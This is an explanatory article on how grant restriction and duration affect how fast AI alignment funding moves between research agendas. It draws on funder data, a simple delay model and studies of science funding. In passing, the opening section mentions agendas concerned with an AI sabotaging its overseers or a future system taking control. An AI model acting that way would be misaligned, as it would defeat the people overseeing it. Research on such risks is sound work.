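# How general support and multi-year grants speed up or slow down shifts in AI alignment research

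## What a grant fixes and what it leaves open

AI alignment research is the study of how to make AI systems, especially more capable future ones, do what people want and not act against human interests. Researchers disagree about what that takes. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (Jha, Svarc and Bagiński, 2026) distinguishes three aims: getting a system to carry out its tasks reliably, keeping deployed systems from contributing to harmful social trends, and preventing a future system with goals of its own from taking control. The largest philanthropic funders give mainly to reduce catastrophic risks from AI, so they are closest to the third aim.

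Most alignment research belongs to a research agenda, a connected set of questions and methods that an organization pursues over several projects. *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025*, an annual survey from Arb Research, lists dozens. Some researchers study the insides of neural networks to find out how they compute. Others design procedures for getting useful work from an AI that may be trying to sabotage its overseers.

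Nobody knows which agendas will succeed, and finding out is slow. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) describes aligning superintelligent AI as an unsolved problem that researchers study through proxies, such as honesty tests, before judging how far the results apply to the problem itself. An agenda can therefore produce respectable papers for years while its relevance to that problem remains uncertain. New agendas also appear quickly. One began with the finding that training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour can make it misbehave much more widely, and the *Shallow review* already lists 17 outputs on it.

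Funders may also change their minds about the danger itself. Work that stops language models from making things up is progress for anyone who wants reliable systems. But Jha and colleagues point out that someone worried about takeover may not welcome this work unless it comes with specific countermeasures, because it makes the systems more competent. So a funder can have reason to stop funding an agenda that has met all its goals. Moving money and staff from one agenda to another, within or between organizations, is a reallocation, and the terms of a grant strongly influence who can make one.

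### Restriction and duration

The phrase "flexible, long-term funding" combines two separate features of a grant, its restrictions on spending and its duration. General support, also called general operating or unrestricted support, is money that an organization may spend on anything within its mission, while a project grant pays only for a described piece of work. A multi-year grant commits money for more than one year at the outset, whatever the money is for.

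One funder, Open Philanthropy, has made grants in all four combinations. It renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025 (Coefficient Giving, 2025). The general-support examples below come from Open Philanthropy's *Center for AI Safety Exit Grant October 2023* (2023) and *FAR.AI — General Support (2024)* (2024) by Good Ventures, the foundation of Open Philanthropy's main donors, Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. The project grants, both reported by Open Philanthropy, went to MIT and to MATS, a training programme for new alignment researchers.

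| | About a year or less | Several years |
|---|---|---|
| **General support** | Center for AI Safety: $1,866,559, enough for about one year of operations | FAR.AI: $2,160,000 over three years |
| **Project grant** | MATS: $660,000 for the research projects of its winter 2024–25 cohort | MIT: $1,430,000 over three years for Aleksander Madry's work on adversarial robustness (how well a model withstands inputs designed to fool it) |

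A group can spend a general support grant on anything within its mission, so the freedom the grant gives depends on how broad that mission is. FAR.AI exists to incubate and accelerate research agendas, so it can drop one and take up another without leaving its mission. A group founded to pursue a single idea has less freedom to change direction with the same kind of grant.

A funder can also tie a project grant to a particular person. Levine (2019), in *Questions We Ask Ourselves Before Making a Grant*, explains that Open Philanthropy sometimes made money conditional on particular people's involvement and control, because it was often backing individuals inside larger institutions. Good Ventures' *Arizona State University — Adversarial Robustness Research* (2022) describes one such grant, of $200,000 over three years for work led by Chaowei Xiao. When Xiao moved to the University of Wisconsin–Madison,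 the remaining $180,707 went there too. Arizona State could not keep the money for another researcher, and the topic stayed the same.

Public notices don't always give both features. Good Ventures' *Apollo Research — General Support* (2024) records $2,178,700 for an organization that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, but gives no term. The sum can also change after the award, as FAR.AI's did in July 2025. Studying whether organizations change direction around the time their grants run out requires the expiry dates, which have to be guessed for grants like Apollo's.

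### Who can redirect the money, and when

A funder has the most influence before it makes a grant, when it can decline, offer less, or ask for something different. Levine describes staff asking applicants what they would do with twice the money. In such talks, a flu-vaccine proposal from the University of Washington grew to include a system for designing proteins.

Once the term begins, the grantee controls how general support is spent. Its leaders can close a line of research and move the staff to another the next day without anyone's permission. Under a project grant, they can change methods within the project description but must ask the funder before going outside it. A funder of general support can still argue or offer new money for work it prefers, but it ordinarily can't take the grant back because it has lost faith in the agenda.

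When a grant expires, control returns to the funder, which decides whether to renew it and at what size. Bridgespan's *How do I decide whether or not to continue funding?* (2016) lists the options as renewing, leaving with some transitional support, or leaving without it. Very few people may make this decision. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that a typical grant now needs active sign-off from only one person besides the staff member who investigated it.

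A grantee can do exactly what it promised and still fall below the funder's funding bar when its grant comes up for renewal, because the bar changes. The bar is the lowest expected value for money at which the funder will make a grant. Levine gave an example from global health, where Open Philanthropy was considering raising its bar because the charity evaluator GiveWell kept finding better uses for the money.

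If a funder decides not to renew its support, it may make an exit grant, a last grant that gives the organization time to adjust. GiveWell's *UC Berkeley — Research Support Exit Grant* explains that such grants give a programme time to look for other money, spare staff and beneficiaries a sudden closure, and protect the funder's reputation. That grant was $88,000, which covered one more year at the old rate plus a small cost-of-living increase. The Center for AI Safety's grant in the table was also an exit grant. Because it was general support, the leaders could spend the year on whatever they judged would keep the organization going, including work that a new funder might prefer.

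An organization's savings also matter, because they let it keep control of its agenda after a grant ends. Its runway is how long it can operate on the money it already has. A group that spends $2 million a year and has $3 million in the bank has a runway of eighteen months. Leaders with two years of reserves can continue an agenda their funder has given up on, or start one the funder never liked. Restricted money helps less because it extends the runway of only the named project.

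### The funders

How much a single renewal matters depends on how many other funders there are. The fullest public count is Manifund's regularly revised *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026). Manifund is itself a small funder and runs a platform for public grant proposals. The sums below come from the November 1, 2026 edition and cover all of AI safety, including policy work and training as well as alignment research. The last column draws on the bulletin's profiles of the funders.

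| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Mostly supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409m | $1bn | Organizations |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60m | $200m | Organizations |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35m | $64m | Organizations |
| Macroscopic | $30m | $100m | Organizations and individuals |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | about $15m | $40m | Urgent gaps; few grants itemized |
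| Schmidt Sciences | $10m | $20m | Academic research projects |
| Manifund | $6m | $8m | Projects |
| Transformative AI Fund (until August 2026 the Long-Term Future Fund) | $1.2m | $4m | Individuals, new organizations, new projects |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250m | No list of safety grants yet |
| Astralis Foundation | not given | $100m | Organizations |
| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $45m | First results not yet out |
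| BlueDot Impact | almost nothing | $11m | Individuals and projects |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | not given | about $10m | Individuals and young organizations |

Many of these figures are best guesses. The OpenAI Foundation's $250 million is extrapolated from about $130 million in grants that it said in June it was finalizing. Longview's $200 million comes from hiring materials no longer on its site, and the Tactical Opportunities Fund's 2026 figure comes from private communications. Some money is counted twice, once when Coefficient Giving pays BlueDot and again when BlueDot pays someone else. Even the well-documented figures depend on what is counted. Coefficient Giving puts its 2025 commitments to technical safety, security and fieldbuilding at $351 million, while Manifund reaches $409 million by adding up two of its funds.

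According to the summer 2026 edition of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, the Survival and Flourishing Fund planned to give $20–40 million that year, and Lightcone Commons planned to give about $20 million in its first round. By November, expected giving from both had risen well above those amounts.

The rough proportions are more reliable than the dollar amounts. By Manifund's numbers, Coefficient Giving supplied about 70% of what the listed funders gave in 2025 and may supply a little over half in 2026. For many organizations, then, one funder's renewal decision has probably mattered more than all the others combined. Some organizations have broader support. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) names Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund among the backers behind one year's commitments, and an organization with that range of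 backers can lose one and keep operating.

Funders that back individuals and projects tend to give smaller grants for shorter periods. The Transformative AI Fund typically gives $10,000 to $150,000, and BlueDot's seed grants run for six to twelve months. Schmidt Sciences works largely through calls for proposals, which are public invitations to apply for funding in areas it chooses. Its latest call, on safety among many interacting AI systems, offered up to $1 million over one or two years. A researcher who relies on grants like these faces a new funding decision almost every year, however freely they can spend the money.

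Long, unrestricted funding can also reach a researcher as a short grant for one purpose, when the organization that receives it makes grants of its own. In 2025 Coefficient Giving gave BlueDot, then essentially a training organization, $25.6 million of general support over three years. In 2026 BlueDot began making grants at scale, and by November Manifund had counted 1,276 of them. No public source shows how much of the general support paid for these grants, and Coefficient Giving gave BlueDot a separate grant when it transferred one of its own programmes to BlueDot.

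### The guidance of 2019

Open Philanthropy publicly explained how it thought about these choices. Levine's post, adapted from internal guidance for staff who recommend grants, covers every cause the funder worked on, not just AI.

In deciding how long a grant should last, Open Philanthropy started from what the grantee needed in order to plan. It generally aimed to commit to more than one year up front when the work would take several years. Levine's example is the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy research group that got five years because it had to recruit key people and build expertise slowly. The Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley also got a five-year grant. Levine thought two or three years would often be enough for small organizations. In that time, a small group can learn new things, change direction and find other funders.

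Recent grants to much larger organizations are bigger, but their terms stay within that range. Coefficient Giving describes more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, an alignment laboratory, and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress.

The guidance leans against restricting grants. Levine argues that grantees usually know their work better than the funder does, so it is better to find people who share the funder's key goals and let them work out the details. Staff who notice they are steering someone towards a favourite project should ask whether that person might know better what the field needs. Levine adds that a restriction may change little because money is fungible. A grant for a project that the organization would have done anyway frees its other money for something else.

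Open Philanthropy had long leaned this way. Toner had already written in *Our Grantmaking So Far* that if a person or organization was strong enough, the funder would rather not worry much about whether the idea looked strong. But in *Key Questions about Philanthropy, Part 3*, the funder's co-founder, Karnofsky (2015), raised early doubts. He objected that people are hard to judge without a track record, and that nonprofits lack the shared measure of success that profit gives businesses. An outstanding leader may succeed entirely on their own terms, and the grant may still be a poor one by the funder's values.

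That objection is especially strong in alignment research, where the funder and grantee may not even mean the same thing by "alignment". The guidance doesn't address it directly, but the funder still has a remedy. Staff wrote down predictions about how a grant would turn out, in numbers where they could, and reviewed them when deciding on renewal. This lets the grantee direct the work during the term, while the funder checks its predictions at the end.

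## How grant terms set the speed of a change in direction

The terms of a grant also affect how soon money leaves a disappointing agenda. A simple model, created for this reference as an illustration and not a finding from the literature, gives rough estimates of this effect.

### How long bad news waits

A grant lasts T years. At a random moment in the term, evidence arrives that the grantee's research agenda is not worth continuing. The delay is the time from that moment until the money stops funding that agenda.

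Under a project grant, only the funder can act on news that favors a new direction, and it does so at renewal. The news is equally likely to come at any point in the T-year term, so the funder waits T/2 years on average for the grant to expire. It then takes another *a* years to investigate, making the expected delay T/2 + *a* years.

Under general support, the grantee can respond to the news without waiting for the funder. It does so with probability *p*, and the change takes *d* years. Otherwise it continues its existing work until the funder can redirect the money. The expected delay is p·d + (1 − p)(T/2 + a).

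Suppose *a* and *d* are both half a year. The expected delay is then one year with one-year project grants, 1.5 − *p* years with two-year general support, and 2 − 1.5*p* years with three-year general support. General support therefore has a shorter expected delay than one-year project grants only if *p* exceeds 1/2 for two-year support, or 2/3 for three-year support.

| Term | Delay, project grant | Delay, general support, p = 0.25 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.75 | p needed to beat one-year project grants |
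|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.75 | 0.63 | anything above 0 |
| 2 years | 1.50 | 1.25 | 1.00 | 0.75 | above 1/2 |
| 3 years | 2.00 | 1.63 | 1.25 | 0.88 | above 2/3 |
| 5 years | 3.00 | 2.38 | 1.75 | 1.13 | above 4/5 |

Between grants of the same length, general support always allows a faster change in direction here, even if the grantee rarely acts on bad news. Longer grants slow the change down. Levine thought two or three years was enough for many small organizations. With a two-year grant, the grantee has to act on bad news more than half the time before its freedom makes up for the longer wait. With a three-year grant, it has to do so more than two thirds of the time.

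The grantee also has to change direction quickly. If it needs a full year to redirect its staff, three-year general support can't beat one-year project grants at any value of *p*. These figures are averages, and individual waits can be much longer. When bad news comes in the third month of a five-year grant, a funder that can act only at renewal waits almost five years.

*p* is the hardest number to know. *The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020) gives one reason to expect it to be well below one. The paper used data from the US National Institutes of Health to estimate how much money it takes to get scientists to change topic, and found that even a small change required a substantial amount. A small AI laboratory can probably change direction for less money than a biomedical one, since much of its work is programming. But its leaders may have founded it to pursue the agenda that is now in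 trouble.

### Where the model is too simple

In the model, bad news is equally likely at any time, which is reasonable for outside events such as the release of a new AI system. But a project's own results tend to come towards the end, so the wait for a renewal is shorter than T/2. A funder can also start investigating before the grant expires, which removes some or all of *a*.

Project grantees may have more freedom than they do in the model. Carnehl, Ottaviani and Preusser (2024) explain in *Designing Scientific Grants* that research grants are upfront payments without enforceable goals, and funders may be unable to control exactly how researchers use them. Suppose half of all project grantees change direction within six months, with or without asking. The delay on one-year project grants then drops to nine months, and three-year general support beats them only if *p* exceeds 5/6.

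Savings have a similar effect. If the group with general support has enough savings to fund eighteen months of work on the old agenda and the project grantee has no savings, *p* again has to exceed 5/6.

The funder may also misread the evidence. If it misses the bad news at half of its renewals, the expected delay on one-year project grants doubles to two years. On three-year project grants it rises from two years to five, because each mistake lasts another full term. The break-even value for three-year general support stays at 2/3, since the wait grows in proportion to the term, but the mistakes cause much longer delays.

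A bigger problem is that the news is rarely clear. Suppose an agenda has an even chance of being good, and that a good agenda has a disappointing year 60% of the time and a bad one 90% of the time. The chance that the agenda is good falls only to 40% after one disappointing year, and is still 23% after three in a row. A group that switches after the first disappointing year will change direction very quickly, but 40% of the time it will have dropped a good agenda. The model counts only the delay after news that really is bad, so it leaves out the loss from dropping good agendas.

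Under general support, a group can leave a failing agenda quickly and then spend two years on one that is no better. Carnehl and colleagues cite theoretical work holding that scientists should choose their own questions in the early stages of research, even though some will go astray.

A research group may also never quite abandon its original direction. Writing about business strategy in *What Is Not a Real Option*, Adner and Levinthal argue that when exploration keeps changing an organization's options, its decisions about what to abandon become less structured. A research group can usually reframe its question after a poor result. The reframing may be good science, but it means the group never reaches a point where the original idea has plainly failed. When a grant comes up for renewal, somebody at least has to decide whether the work should continue.

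### Why tolerance of failure can produce more change

So far we have treated *p* as a fixed trait of the grantee, but it probably depends on the grant. A group that expects to lose its money if it admits failure has a reason to avoid finding out that it has failed, or to keep quiet about it. Manso (2011), in *Motivating Innovation*, worked out what sort of contract would make people willing to try things that will probably fail.

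In Manso's model, someone works for two periods, each ending in success or failure. They can use an established method with a known chance of success or a new one with an uncertain chance. The new method looks worse at first, but a single success would make it look better than the established one. Manso uses "exploration" to mean trying the new method first, then keeping it if it succeeds or returning to the established method if it fails.

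Suppose the known method works half the time, and the new one would have an 80% chance of working in the second period if it succeeded in the first. Using the known method twice gives one success on average. Trying the new method first gives more if its initial chance of success is above about 38%. At 40%, the worker can expect 0.1 fewer successes in the first period but 0.12 more in the second, because they can keep the new method if it worked and return to the known one if it didn't.

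Manso then adds an employer, who sees the successes and failures but not which method the worker used, or whether they worked at all. If the employer rewards success in the first period, the worker will choose the known method, which is the surest way to get the reward. So the best contract for exploration pays nothing for early success alone, but pays for success in both periods and for a success that follows a failure. If the new method is unlikely enough to succeed, the contract also pays for early failure, because failure is then better evidence that the worker tried something new than two successes would be. A worker who fails and then succeeds earns more than one who succeeds and then fails.

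A series of short contracts can't reproduce this. Each has to pay for results in its own period, so the worker goes back to the known method if it pays for success and has a reason to do nothing if it pays for failure. Manso proves that exploration always costs the employer more under short contracts. If the new method is demanding enough relative to the known one, no series of short contracts will get the worker to try it.

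The threat of dismissal discourages both idleness and risk-taking. When employees are more tempted to play safe than to slack off, the employer does best by promising to keep them on even if it would later prefer to let them go. Manso gives academic tenure as an example.

Exploration in Manso's model includes giving up the new method when it fails, and the contract pays people who do so and then succeed, so the model doesn't support persisting with a bad idea. Manso also finds that the employer has to share what it knows about first-period results, because otherwise the worker can't tell when to give up the new method. For grants, this suggests committing for several years, giving the group frank feedback early, and not basing renewal on the first year's results. If the theory is right, *p* should be higher under a long grant than a short one, which would make the break-even values easier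 to reach.

A promise to tolerate failure has to be believable. Manso describes a team at Bank of America that ran experiments in 25 branches with a target failure rate of 30%. Only 10% failed in the first year. The team's leader explained that the team was still trying to win the bank's acceptance and might not get it if too many experiments failed. A grantee who has to ask the same funder for the next grant is in much the same position.

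The theory may not carry over directly for other reasons too. Funders don't normally pay bonuses, so the long-term reward is mostly the next grant, which a researcher can lose if the funding bar rises. Alignment also has no close equivalent of Manso's known method, since nobody knows the success rate of even the established agendas. And grant length on its own may have only a small effect. In *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, Myers and Tham (2023) asked US professors about hypothetical grants and found that longer ones made only tenured professors more willing to take risks, and only slightly.

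### Why funders keep the option to stop

Venture capitalists usually fund a new company in stages and decide at each one whether to continue, because they are bad at telling in advance which companies will succeed. At one large and successful US firm, the correlation between the partners' first ratings and the companies' eventual performance was only 0.1 (Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf, 2015, *Financing Entrepreneurial Experimentation*).

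Their main example is a company that needs $11 million and has a 1% chance of being worth $1 billion. The expected return is $10 million, so nobody should invest. But suppose an experiment could show whether the chance is really 10% or zero, with a one-in-ten probability that it is 10%. If it is 10%, investing $11 million returns an expected $100 million, a gain of $89 million. If it is zero, the investor walks away. The experiment is therefore worth a tenth of $89 million, and an investor should be willing to pay up to $8.9 million for it, even though the project wasn't worth $11 million outright.

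All of that value comes from being able to stop. If the investor promised to finish the project whatever the experiment showed, it would be making the original losing bet and paying for the experiment too.

A one-year grant gives a philanthropic funder much the same option. It can try ten unproven agendas for a year and continue with two, whereas committing to all ten for five years would use up its budget. But the option's value depends on how much the funder learns during the year. If the experiment in the example were weaker, ruling the company out half the time and otherwise raising its chance only to 2%, it would be worth $4.5 million. If it changed nobody's mind, it would be worth nothing. A year of alignment research may well be closer to the weak experiment, because good results on a proxy don't settle whether the agenda will help with the real problem.

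Staging also affects which work gets money. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf argue that investors drift towards industries where early tests are cheap and informative, whether or not society most needs new ideas there. A funder that reviews every agenda annually could similarly drift towards research that produces some result within twelve months. Theoretical work that takes four years to produce its first useful result would then be at a disadvantage, even if the funder had no bias against theory.

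This conflicts with Manso's advice less than it seems to, because the two theories are about different decisions. Manso asks how to get a person to explore once they have the money. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf (2013), in *Innovation and the Financial Guillotine*, ask which projects a funder will back if it applies one policy to all of them. They accept that tolerance makes people more willing to experiment, but argue that it also makes experiments more expensive for the funder, which has to keep paying after bad results. A tolerant funder will therefore choose safer projects. They make the same point about company boards. A board that offers long contracts is likely to choose an experienced chief executive, while a board that can fire its chief executive can more easily try an unknown one.

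This suggests that an alignment funder that gives only long, unrestricted grants will tend to give them to people with a track record. Those grantees will be free to explore, but newcomers with stranger ideas may get nothing. Short grants allow more newcomers to be funded, but each of them then has to worry about the next renewal.

Funding in stages is also risky when money is unreliable. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf describe healthy companies that pass their early tests but still fail because investors have become less willing to invest by the time the next round is due. More money upfront protects these companies, but it leaves investors less able to stop funding them. Alignment groups that depend on one large funder run a similar risk, though it is smaller while budgets are growing.

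### When AI changes during the grant

A programme at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funder, shows how quickly a plan can go out of date. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI programme thesis*, the original plan, published in early 2024, was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical industries under mathematical guarantees. One part of the programme would develop AI systems that used its mathematical tools. ARIA's *TA2 Phase 2 programme solicitation call* scheduled the second phase of that part from the start of 2026 to the end of 2027, with technical milestones and quarterly progress reports.

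In November 2025, ARIA (2025) announced that it would put its effort into the tools themselves. The programme's director, David Dalrymple, said every leading AI model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected. ARIA cancelled the part of the programme for building specialized AI systems and reallocated £18 million it had set aside for fine-tuning models. By May 2026, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page listed a narrower focus on the tools and their use in cybersecurity.

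The assumptions behind ARIA's programme, which was meant to last until the end of 2027, no longer held after less than two years. ARIA changed course weeks before the second phase was due to start. If a project grant had just begun, ARIA would have had to wait two years, until renewal, to change the work, unless the recipients agreed to change it sooner. With general support, the recipients might have changed it themselves. This is one case, as described by the funder, and it is too early to know whether the new direction is better.

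In the delay model, faster AI progress makes events that undermine an agenda more common, and the first one comes earlier in the grant. Suppose these events happen every eighteen months on average, at a steady rate. In a three-year grant that sees at least one, the first comes after about a year. The funder then has nearly two years to wait, rather than the year and a half in the simple model. This raises the break-even value of *p* from 0.67 to about 0.72, so long grants need more responsive grantees when AI is moving fast.

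In Manso's theory, whether exploration is worthwhile depends on which methods the new AI systems make obsolete. Consider again the known method that works half the time and the new one that works 80% of the time after an initial success. If better AI systems cut the known method's chance to 20% in the second period and don't affect the new one, exploration is worthwhile from an initial chance of about 31%, down from 38%. If they instead cut the new method's later chance from 80% to 50%, exploration is no longer worth any early sacrifice. Long, tolerant grants therefore make sense for work that should still matter with later systems, but make little sense for work tied to the weaknesses of this year's models. It is often hard to tell these two kinds of work apart when the grant begins.

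On the staged view, fast progress generally favours short commitments because the funder can learn more before its next decision. Cheaper experiments would strengthen the case for short commitments. Ewens, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf (2013) argue that when a first test costs less, the option to stop becomes more valuable relative to tolerance of failure. If AI systems can write and run more of the code for alignment experiments, a small grant will buy a better first test than it used to. But a test on this year's models may be of little use for predicting the next generation, and the funder would then be free to stop without having learned much from the year it paid for.

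New models also don't appear on the funder's renewal dates. One way to deal with this is a three-year general support grant that the funder may end after any year. If *p* stayed the same, this would be faster than either of the grant types it combines. At a *p* of 0.75, the expected delay would be about seven and a half months, compared with ten and a half without the annual breaks. But the breaks bring back the threat that Manso's long contract removes, and a group that fears losing its money may become slower to admit that something has failed. If the breaks lowered *p* from 0.75 to 0.25, the delay would be ten and a half months, the same as without them.

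## What studies of science funding and philanthropy show

Whether long general support beats short project grants depends mostly on *p*, the chance that a grantee acts on bad news before the funder does. Nobody has measured *p* for alignment groups. The closest evidence comes from biomedical research, where two large American funders have supported similar scientists on very different terms.

### Hughes investigators and NIH grantees

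The National Institutes of Health (NIH) mostly funds proposed projects, while the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private philanthropy, funds scientists without requiring them to propose a specific project. In *Incentives and Creativity*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2011) compared Hughes investigators with similarly accomplished scientists on NIH grants. The Institute's terms are close to the long, failure-tolerant contracts that Manso recommends in his theoretical work.

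The Institute picks scientists who are already doing very well, so comparing them with the average NIH grantee would mainly show that it picks good people. The study therefore estimates from each scientist's record how likely they were to become a Hughes investigator, and gives more weight to the NIH scientists whose records look most like an investigator's. It then compares how each group's work changed over time, which removes the effect of any lasting difference between the groups in talent or appetite for risk.

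Hughes investigators went on to produce more high-impact papers and more low-impact ones, and they were more likely to change the direction of their research. Better scientists, or better-funded ones, should have more successes without more failures, so having more of both suggests that the investigators made riskier choices.

Even so, counts of hits and failures can rise simply because a laboratory publishes more. If a laboratory publishes 20 papers, two might be hits and four might be failures. If it then grows by half and works as before, it will have three hits and six failures without having taken more risk. The change of direction doesn't have this problem, and it's the result closest to reallocation.

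Weighting can correct only for recorded differences. If the Institute's reviewers noticed that a scientist was about to try something new, and chose them partly for that reason, the change of direction would have happened without the grant. Myers and Tham also point out that Hughes grants were larger, lasted longer and had fewer constraints, which makes it hard to tell which feature was responsible for any effect.

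The NIH scientists in the comparison probably had some freedom too. According to the blog Nintil, applicants for project grants have often done part of the proposed work already, and they spend some of the money on other things, though they mostly work on what they proposed. The study may therefore understate the effect of full freedom compared with a strictly enforced project grant.

The difference in length is also modest. According to Nintil, the NIH's standard grant, the R01, has lengthened over time to five years. The Institute's terms were also five years until 2017, when it extended them to seven, Nature reports.

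This is encouraging evidence for small alignment organizations that people with freedom and time use them to change direction. But the investigators were an elite group running their own laboratories, and one who lost the Institute's support could still apply to the NIH. An alignment group that loses its main funder may have no comparable alternative, so its director has more reason to avoid a risky change.

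### Longer grants with the restrictions held constant

Myers and Tham tried to separate the effect of a grant's length from that of its other features. They asked 4,175 professors at about 150 American universities to imagine receiving a grant of between $100,000 and $2 million, lasting two to ten years, with the amount and length set at random. The professors could spend the money on any research project, so every grant was equally flexible, and any difference between short and long grants came from length alone.

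Each professor then picked the two most important of five changes that the grant would let them make. The table shows how often they picked each change. Its last two columns apply the study's regression estimates to the shortest and longest grants, and to the smallest and largest.

| Change in research | Share who chose it | Ten years instead of two | $2 million instead of $100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
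| Expand ongoing projects | 61% | +3 points | +8 points |
| Take more risk | 53% | +2 points | +5 points |
| Work faster | 36% | −9 points | −7 points |
| Pursue work less related to current projects | 33% | +1 point | −5 points |
| Improve accuracy | 17% | +3 points | −1 point |

Making a grant five times as long raised the share of professors choosing new directions by about one percentage point, with a margin of error from a fall of about three points to a rise of about six. Even a six-point rise would leave most professors' choices unchanged. Myers and Tham estimate that lengthening or enlarging a grant by 15–30%, a change funders might realistically make, would shift the share choosing any strategy by only one or two points.

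The clearest effect of a longer grant was that fewer professors chose to work faster. That could be good if they had been rushing to secure the next grant. But a group that hurries less could also be slower to change research direction, and in the delay model this can cancel the benefit of general support.

Larger grants led professors to expand what they were already doing. They also seemed to discourage new directions, although that effect could be due to chance once Myers and Tham correct for their ten comparisons. They suggest that a new line of work may need specialized people who are hard to find, so a small sum is enough to explore it but a large one is difficult to use. Companies seem to behave differently. Myers and Tham cite Krieger and colleagues, who found that drug companies explored more novel molecules after a cash windfall.

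An alignment laboratory resembles the company because its leaders can assign staff to a new problem, but it also resembles the professor because a few people's expertise determines what it can do well. The two findings point in opposite directions, and neither comes from an organization much like one, so it would be rash to assume that a bigger unrestricted grant makes such a laboratory more adventurous.

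Doubling the length of a grant increased willingness to take risks by about seven points more among tenured professors than among those without tenure. Few people at independent alignment organizations have anything like tenure. Financial reserves might provide some of the same security, in which case a long grant would increase risk-taking more at organizations that already had them. This is a guess based on the professors' answers, and nobody has tested it on nonprofits.

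This survey is limited evidence, partly because only 3.3% of the people invited completed it. The salaries that respondents gave mostly agreed with public records, and their grants and publications resembled those of people who didn't answer. The researchers also varied the reminders and rewards at random, which let them adjust for the kind of person who responds. These checks don't show whether professors would do what they said.

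The professors were also imagining an unexpected windfall, whereas *p* depends on what researchers do when an agenda disappoints. They might respond much more strongly to learning that their current research had failed than to a longer deadline. So the survey is fairly good evidence that grant length alone doesn't make researchers restless, but weak evidence about how they respond to disappointing results.

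### The cost of changing subject

Freedom to change direction is worth less if changing is expensive. Myers found that changing direction is expensive for NIH scientists, though the amount is much less certain.

In a 2018 draft, Myers estimated that moving a scientist by one standard deviation, which he called a qualitatively small difference, took four times the usual funding, or an extra $1 million a year. This implies that the usual amount was about $330,000 a year. The abstract of the version he published in 2020 gives no figure. The American Council on Science and Health, summarizing Myers's research, reports that scientists wanted an award about 65% larger than they might have received for continuing their existing work. None of these numbers is suitable for an alignment funder's budget.

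Myers studied how scientists responded when the NIH offered money for topics it had chosen, so the estimates show what it costs to attract people to the funder's idea. A scientist who has found a better idea of their own may need much less persuasion to switch to it. Under general support the grantee chooses the topic, so *p* could be higher than Myers's results suggest.

According to the same summary, many of the scientists who took the money returned to their main interests once the award ended. So a funder can pay for a few years of work on a topic without causing a lasting change in anyone's research agenda.

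Researchers who change subject may do worse work for a while. In *The pivot penalty in research* (2025), Hill and co-authors examined papers and patents and found that new work tends to have less impact the further it is from the researcher's previous work. This is a reason not to treat every change of direction as a sign of health. The American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020) argues, by contrast, that many breakthroughs come when researchers take on unfamiliar problems. Both can be true if most large moves disappoint but a few lead to breakthroughs.

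A group whose agenda is in trouble, though, has to compare the new agenda with continuing the old one, not with the successful work it used to do. Suppose a year on the failing agenda is worth 0.7 and a year on a good new one is worth 1, except for the first year, which is worth 0.5 because everyone is learning. With one year of funding left, staying produces more (0.7 versus 0.5), but with two years left, switching does (1.5 versus 1.4).

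So a short grant can make it sensible for a group to continue work it no longer believes in, even if nobody is hiding anything from the funder. This is another reason *p* should rise with grant length, separate from Manso's point about tolerating failure. The result depends heavily on how long the learning lasts. If the second year were worth only 0.8, the group would need more than two years of funding before switching became the better choice.

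The penalty could be smaller in alignment than in biology. A researcher who moves from one set of experiments on language models to another may still be able to use most of their skills, while one who moves from experiments to mathematical theory probably won't. Impact in the wider scientific literature is also a poor guide to whether research will help to control a dangerous AI system. Familiar work may be easier for other researchers to build on but less useful for that purpose.

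### When the renewal comes late

Short grants also mean more renewals, and renewals can come late even when the funder wants to continue. NIH grants usually run for several years and scientists can apply to renew them, but the decision sometimes comes after the old money has run out. Tham (2020) found that in the two years around these delays, laboratories' spending fell by more than 20% in an average month and by more than 90% at the lowest point. Most of the reduction came from paying employees less. Laboratories with other grants cut their spending less.

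The Good Science Project's *The Value of Stability in Scientific Funding* describes a related study that used tax and unemployment insurance records to trace the jobs and earnings of people whose laboratories had their grants renewed, some after an interruption. The interruptions pushed some people out of biomedical research, even though the funder still wanted the work done, since it renewed all the grants.

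Over six years, a group on one-year grants needs five renewals, while a group on three-year grants needs one. If, for illustration, one renewal in ten led to a damaging gap, the first group would have about a 41% chance of at least one such gap and the second a 10% chance. The difference between the groups would be large at any plausible rate.

Alignment organizations with one dominant funder are more exposed to funding gaps in that they lack the other grants that protected some laboratories. But they may be less exposed in other ways, because a private foundation can approve a bridging grant more easily than a government agency can, and an organization with unrestricted savings can keep paying its staff in the meantime.

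Losing staff doesn't always slow reallocation. The field gains from a funding gap if it leads a researcher to leave a failing agenda for a better one at another laboratory. It loses if the researcher leaves alignment research altogether, or if the group loses people it would have needed to start something new. Tham's spending figures don't show which of these happened, so studies that track individual researchers are more useful.

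### Different grants attract different people

Myers and Tham used a second hypothetical offer to measure how much money professors would give up for a longer grant. A donor proposed a shorter grant of a stated size and a longer one with the amount left blank, and the professors filled in the amount that would make the two equally attractive. The shorter grant averaged $782,000 over three and a half years, and the professors would accept an average of $607,000 for one lasting eight years.

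In a simple model of these preferences, a grant's value is proportional to *A*^γ × *D*^(1−γ), where *A* is the amount, *D* is the duration in years, and γ is the weight on money, between 0 and 1. The estimate of γ is about 0.77, so a 1% increase in money is worth more than three times as much as a 1% increase in time. By this formula, a professor would swap $1 million over three years for about $810,000 over six. Adding one year to the average shorter grant was worth about $57,000, or 7% of the grant's value, and excluding the people most willing to give up money for time lowered that figure further.

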